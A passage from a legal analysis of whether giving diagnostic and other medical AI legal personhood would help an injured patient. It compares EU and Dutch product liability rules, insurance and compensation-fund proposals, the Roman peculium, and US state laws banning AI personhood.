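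A patient seeking to hold the software's maker liable would rely mainly on product liability. In 2019, however, Geis and colleagues warned that a maker might argue that software without a device of its own was a service rather than a product. Under the existing Dutch rules, makers can also escape liability if the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market, a defence they could easily raise for software that changes with use.

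The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive behind these rules. Slabbers explains that the new directive covers AI as a product and allows courts to consider the AI's ability to learn, so software can become defective after it reaches the market. A person or organisation that substantially changes a product outside the maker's control also counts as a manufacturer. A hospital that retrained the program on its own scans might therefore be liable as a manufacturer.

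The new directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, but a missed tumour will rarely qualify, because every method of reading X-rays misses some. The presumption for technically complex cases is more useful to the patient. If proof is excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

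The Netherlands and other member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. If the hospital was using the program before then, the patient would normally have to rely on the older rules, even if doctors did not discover the cancer until 2027.

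A second proposal from the European Commission, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims with claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the users' fault had caused the AI's output. Van Staalduinen reports that the proposal has since been withdrawn. Dutch patients have probably lost little, because most have a contract with their care provider and the proposal did not cover contractual claims. Van Kolfschooten and Wijne also thought that the new Dutch rules of evidence would give patients much of the same help.

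### AI that works without a doctor

Autonomous software is a harder test of van den Hoven van Genderen's rule, because the user has little control over the result. One example is LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which assesses from a retinal scan whether the patient may have diabetic retinopathy.

Van Staalduinen compares LumineticsCore with DECIDE, a program that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. He uses a scale that rates how far a system automates each of four stages: collecting information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the treatment. Both programs analyse the data without the doctor's involvement, but LumineticsCore also automates much of the decision, while DECIDE leaves it largely to the doctor. He therefore thinks a wrong decision with LumineticsCore is more likely to fall under the rule on unsuitable aids than the rule on carelessness.

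Van den Hoven van Genderen's approach could produce a different result. If liability depends on control, a doctor who uses LumineticsCore should owe less than one who uses DECIDE. In van Staalduinen's account of Dutch law, less control changes the ground for liability but does not necessarily reduce the amount owed. The Dutch approach is better for the patient, who has even less control over the software than the doctor does.

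American law may leave a larger gap. Van Staalduinen discusses the legal scholar M. N. Duffourc's argument that a doctor who reasonably trusted the software would not be liable, and that the software could not be liable because it is not a person. A claim against the maker could fail because of the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which makers of medical products generally have to warn the doctor rather than the patient.

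Makers could close this gap by accepting liability voluntarily. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind LumineticsCore, has argued for this. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), he, Tobey and Char wrote that makers of autonomous AI should be liable for harm from its diagnoses when doctors use it properly and for its approved purpose. They thought it wrong for doctors to carry full liability for a decision they leave to the software because they are not comfortable making it themselves. Van den Hoven van Genderen, by contrast, predicted that producers would become less willing to accept liability as AI became more autonomous.

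Prescribing goes a step further than diagnosis. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a Nolla Health system that can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

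Van den Hoven van Genderen's rule works fairly well here. A physician who approves a prescription has direct control over it and could share liability for a mistake. By the 501st patient, the physician may never see the prescription, so the company running the system would bear almost all the responsibility. The AI acts with very little supervision, but a patient who has a bad reaction still knows which company to sue, so on his own account the system can remain a legal object.

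## Whether personhood for diagnostic AI would help an injured patient

Suppose the program that labelled the lung cancer patient's X-ray normal is a legal person. To get compensation, the patient needs a defendant, a standard by which a court can judge the reading, and someone with enough money to pay. This is a reconstruction that applies van den Hoven van Genderen's general argument to the case.

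### What the patient would gain

Personhood would let an injured patient sue the diagnostic program itself, much as they could sue a company, with a human representing it in court. The patient can already sue the hospital, so an extra defendant would matter most if nobody else were liable, for example because the hospital used a respected program carefully and the maker had a good defence.

Even if the program were a legal person, a court would have to decide how well it should have read the X-ray. The court could compare it with a competent radiologist or with rival programs. If the program missed a faint tumour that most radiologists would also have missed but most rival programs would have found, it would pass the first test and fail the second. Personhood does not settle which test applies. A legislature that preferred the stricter test could impose it on the hospital or the maker instead.

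The program also has no money unless someone provides it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls payment by a machine that owns nothing "an empty formality". A legislature could let the program keep a fee for each scan, but the hospital would pay the fee, and the maker could empty the account through licence charges unless the law required a minimum balance.

Suppose the patient's damages are €400,000 and the program has €100,000. If only the program is liable, the patient receives €300,000 too little. If the hospital is also liable for the full amount, the patient receives all of it, but would have received it even if the program were not a legal person.

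### The medical proposal

Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, consider a similar case in American law, in which a program that cannot explain its reasoning helps to read mammograms and suggests a wrong diagnosis. They argue that the patient may struggle to get any compensation, because doctors and hospitals have little control over such a program and, in their account, product liability covers a medical device's hardware but not its software.

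One solution they discuss is to make the program a "quasi-juridical person" and require it to have insurance. The patient would sue it for negligence, as if it were a doctor, and the insurer would pay. The program's users could fund the premiums, so that the cost would not fall only on its maker.

They also discuss two alternatives. Under common enterprise liability, which they take from David Vladeck, everyone involved in making and using the system shares responsibility, and nobody has to prove fault. Under Nicholas Price's proposal, hospitals and doctors would have a duty to evaluate the program and validate its results.

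| Proposal | Whom the patient sues | What the patient must prove about the error | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood with insurance | The program | The program was negligent | The insurer, from premiums that users pay |
| Common enterprise liability | The companies and care providers involved | The program caused the harm | The companies and care providers together |
| Duty to evaluate | The hospital or doctor | They did not check the program properly | The hospital, the doctor or their insurer |

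Sullivan and Schweikart conclude that the law needs new models such as AI personhood or common enterprise liability. For the lung cancer patient, common enterprise liability is clearly better, because it removes the need to prove negligence and makes organisations with assets pay. The duty to evaluate would not help if the program missed the tumour even though the hospital had tested it thoroughly. The financial benefit of personhood comes entirely from the insurance, which would pay just as well if the policy covered the hospital or the maker.

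### Insurance and a fund without personhood

The European Parliament (2017) listed insurance and personhood as separate options in the resolution that van den Hoven van Genderen discusses. In paragraph 59(f), it asked the European Commission to consider whether the law should eventually give robots a status of their own. Under this idea, the most advanced autonomous robots, if not others too, would be electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply when robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

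This was a request to study an idea and did not change the law. In paragraph 56, Parliament said responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage".

The other options in paragraph 59 do not require electronic personhood. Producers or owners of certain robots would have to buy insurance, as car owners do, and a compensation fund would pay when no insurance covered the damage. A public register would link each robot to its fund and name the contributors. Note 131 of *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* reproduces the recommendation for compulsory insurance and a fund, so Van den Hoven van Genderen knew of this alternative.

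Insurance can compensate an injured person without the machine being a legal person. Someone hurt in a car accident, for example, can claim from the driver's insurer. Parliament noted that motor insurance covers human mistakes, while robot insurance would have to take into account everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

Suppose hospitals use a program on a million X-rays a year and ten patients receive €200,000 each. The insurer needs €2 million to pay them, or €2 per X-ray, plus its own costs. The sum is the same whether the policy names the program, its maker or the hospitals.

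Insurance would not solve the problem of proof, because a liability insurer pays only if the insured party is liable. Parliament left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which holds liable the person best able to reduce the risk. Under strict liability, the patient would only have to show that the program's harmful functioning caused the injury.

Parliament also suggested that makers, programmers, owners and users might have limited liability if they contributed to a fund, which could have left patients with less money. But in paragraph 52 it insisted that the law should not restrict compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the harm, except for property damage. Together, these paragraphs would allow a cap on compensation for property damage, such as a broken scanner, but not for harm to a patient, such as a missed cancer.

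### Who gains from a ring-fenced fund

The Roman *peculium*, which Pagallo suggests adapting for robots, was a fund that limited an owner's liability. Heine and Quintavalla explain in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (2023) that under early Roman law a slave's contracts did not bind his master, so outsiders were reluctant to trade with slaves. Roman magistrates gradually introduced six remedies. Three made the master liable without a cap, for instance when he had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship. The others limited his liability, most famously to the value of the *peculium*.

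Suppose a slave owed a supplier 300 coins and had a *peculium* of 100. The supplier could recover at most 100 from the master. If the slave also owed the master 40, the master could deduct that first, leaving the supplier 60. If the master had known about the trading, another remedy made him share the *peculium* with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed, so the supplier would receive about 88 coins and the master about 12.

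A cap on liability lets the owner try a new business without risking everything he has, but outsiders are better off if his liability is unlimited. Heine and Quintavalla think limited liability could be a sensible starting point for AI that makes contracts, with insurance for harm outside contracts. They do not think Roman law settles whether robots should be legal persons.

A patient is in a weaker position than a Roman supplier. The supplier could refuse to deal with a slave who had a small *peculium*, or insist on cash, while a patient who needs an X-ray will rarely know how much money is available to pay a claim against the software.

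The *peculium* was for business debts. When a slave wrongfully injured someone, a separate rule required the master to pay compensation or hand over the slave. A patient with cancer would have no use for a diagnostic program handed over in the same way, so the part of Roman law closest to medical injury is of little help.

### Accountability and human rights

In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against electronic persons. According to Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, they worry that robots could violate people's rights without being accountable, and that humans could use robots to avoid liability. Bryson still opposes the idea, as seen in the title of her 2026 blog post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*.

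Van den Hoven van Genderen could best reply that the status he proposes is limited and tied to the robot's function, with human supervision and, if necessary, a guardian. If the law also required adequate insurance, a victim would know whom to contact and could expect payment. This largely answers the worry that nobody could hold the robots to account.

Personhood could still shield the hospital and the maker from liability. If the program's liability replaced theirs, both would have less reason to test the program and correct its faults. The program would not take over that incentive because, as Heine and Quintavalla accept, the threat of liability has no effect on AI itself. If the hospital and the maker remained fully liable, there would be no shield, but the patient would have little reason to want an electronic person.

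Pagallo answers Bryson and her co-authors with his distinction between legal personhood and accountability in business. He thinks whether accountable robots are useful is an empirical question and recommends legal experiments, citing special zones that the Japanese government set up. But his reply has little bearing on the missed cancer, because the patient's injury does not come from a contract the program made.

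Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, made a second attack in March 2018 in an open letter to the Commission. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by one of the signatories, reports that 257 people had signed by 8 June, including experts in AI, robotics, ethics and law. According to Pagallo, the letter rejected three models for a robot's legal status: the natural person, the legal entity (such as a company) and the Anglo-Saxon trust.

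The limited legal status that Van den Hoven van Genderen proposes avoids the human-rights objection to the natural-person model, which he quotes in note 9 of the chapter. A program with this status could hold insurance money without having a right to dignity, pay or citizenship.

The company model is harder to defend. Chesterman points out that people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators. A guardian would give the program a human representative, but that person might be no more able than the radiologist to explain why it missed the tumour.

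The letter also disputed the assumption that humans cannot be held liable for self-learning robots. The missed-cancer case supports the signatories, because the hospital that chose the software and the company that made it are both easy to identify. A patient might still lose against both, but that would be because of the rules on fault and defects, which a legislature can change directly.

### Punishing software

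In the abstract, van den Hoven van Genderen mentions "even criminal liability" when he considers the need for legal personhood. The two are connected because an entity with legal duties could, in principle, commit a crime, as companies can. In his notes, he also refers to animal trials and quotes a biblical rule that a bull that kills someone must be stoned, but its owner is not responsible.

The rule about the bull is an ancient example of the liability shield that worries Bryson. The next verse in Exodus holds the owner responsible if he had been warned that the bull was dangerous. The modern equivalent would be a hospital that kept using a program after learning that it missed cancers.

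Chesterman reports that a few writers want procedures for trying robots and punishing them by reprogramming or, in extreme cases, destruction. For diagnostic software, that would mean correcting the program or withdrawing it from use. A maker can do both without a trial, and neither would compensate the patient. Pagallo observes that most of the debate about AI in criminal law is about the responsibility of humans.

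### Where lawmakers stand

By October 2020, the European Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic persons. Paragraph 7 of its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* called it "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Parliament proposed a regulation that focused on operators, those who control the risks of an AI system. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Courts would presume that operators of other systems were at fault unless they proved otherwise.

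The lung cancer patient might have had only the weaker protection. Parliament contrasted high-risk systems, which endanger strangers in public places, with systems used on people who have consented, such as hospital patients having surgery. Reading a patient's X-ray is closer to surgery than to using a robot in a public square. Parliament also rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance.

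Its rule for several operators would have been more useful. Suppose a hospital and a separate company that runs the software's support services are both liable for €400,000, and the hospital had a quarter of the control. The patient could claim the full amount from the hospital, which could then recover €300,000 from the company. This keeps van den Hoven van Genderen's link between liability and control while letting the patient claim full compensation, and it does not require the program to be a legal person.

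The 2020 resolution was not binding either, but the EU's new product liability directive also makes companies, rather than AI systems, pay.

Some American states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood by statute. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* traces these laws to a bill Idaho enacted in 2022, which denied legal personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

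The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states with such laws or bills by June 2026. Oklahoma's House of Representatives had passed its bill 94 to 2. The article listed Tennessee's bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had already signed it.

The newer bills target AI directly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. Under the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, an AI system could not be a person or a spouse. Part of the motive is the fear that companies could use AI personhood to evade responsibility, which Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate* reports among lawmakers and legal experts.

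AI Frontiers and The Regulatory Review both publish arguments that such bans are premature. The Regulatory Review also claims that the bans close the question permanently, which is too strong because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute.

A ban on AI personhood would make little difference to an injured patient, who could still sue the doctor, the hospital or the maker. It could be a bigger obstacle to van den Hoven van Genderen's care robot, because the Missouri bill excludes "any form of legal personhood", which probably covers his limited status too. Such a ban might still allow one of Chesterman's options, in which the law could recognise some AI systems as agents that act for humans but never in their own name. That would be enough for a care robot to order dressings on behalf of the social service that sent it.
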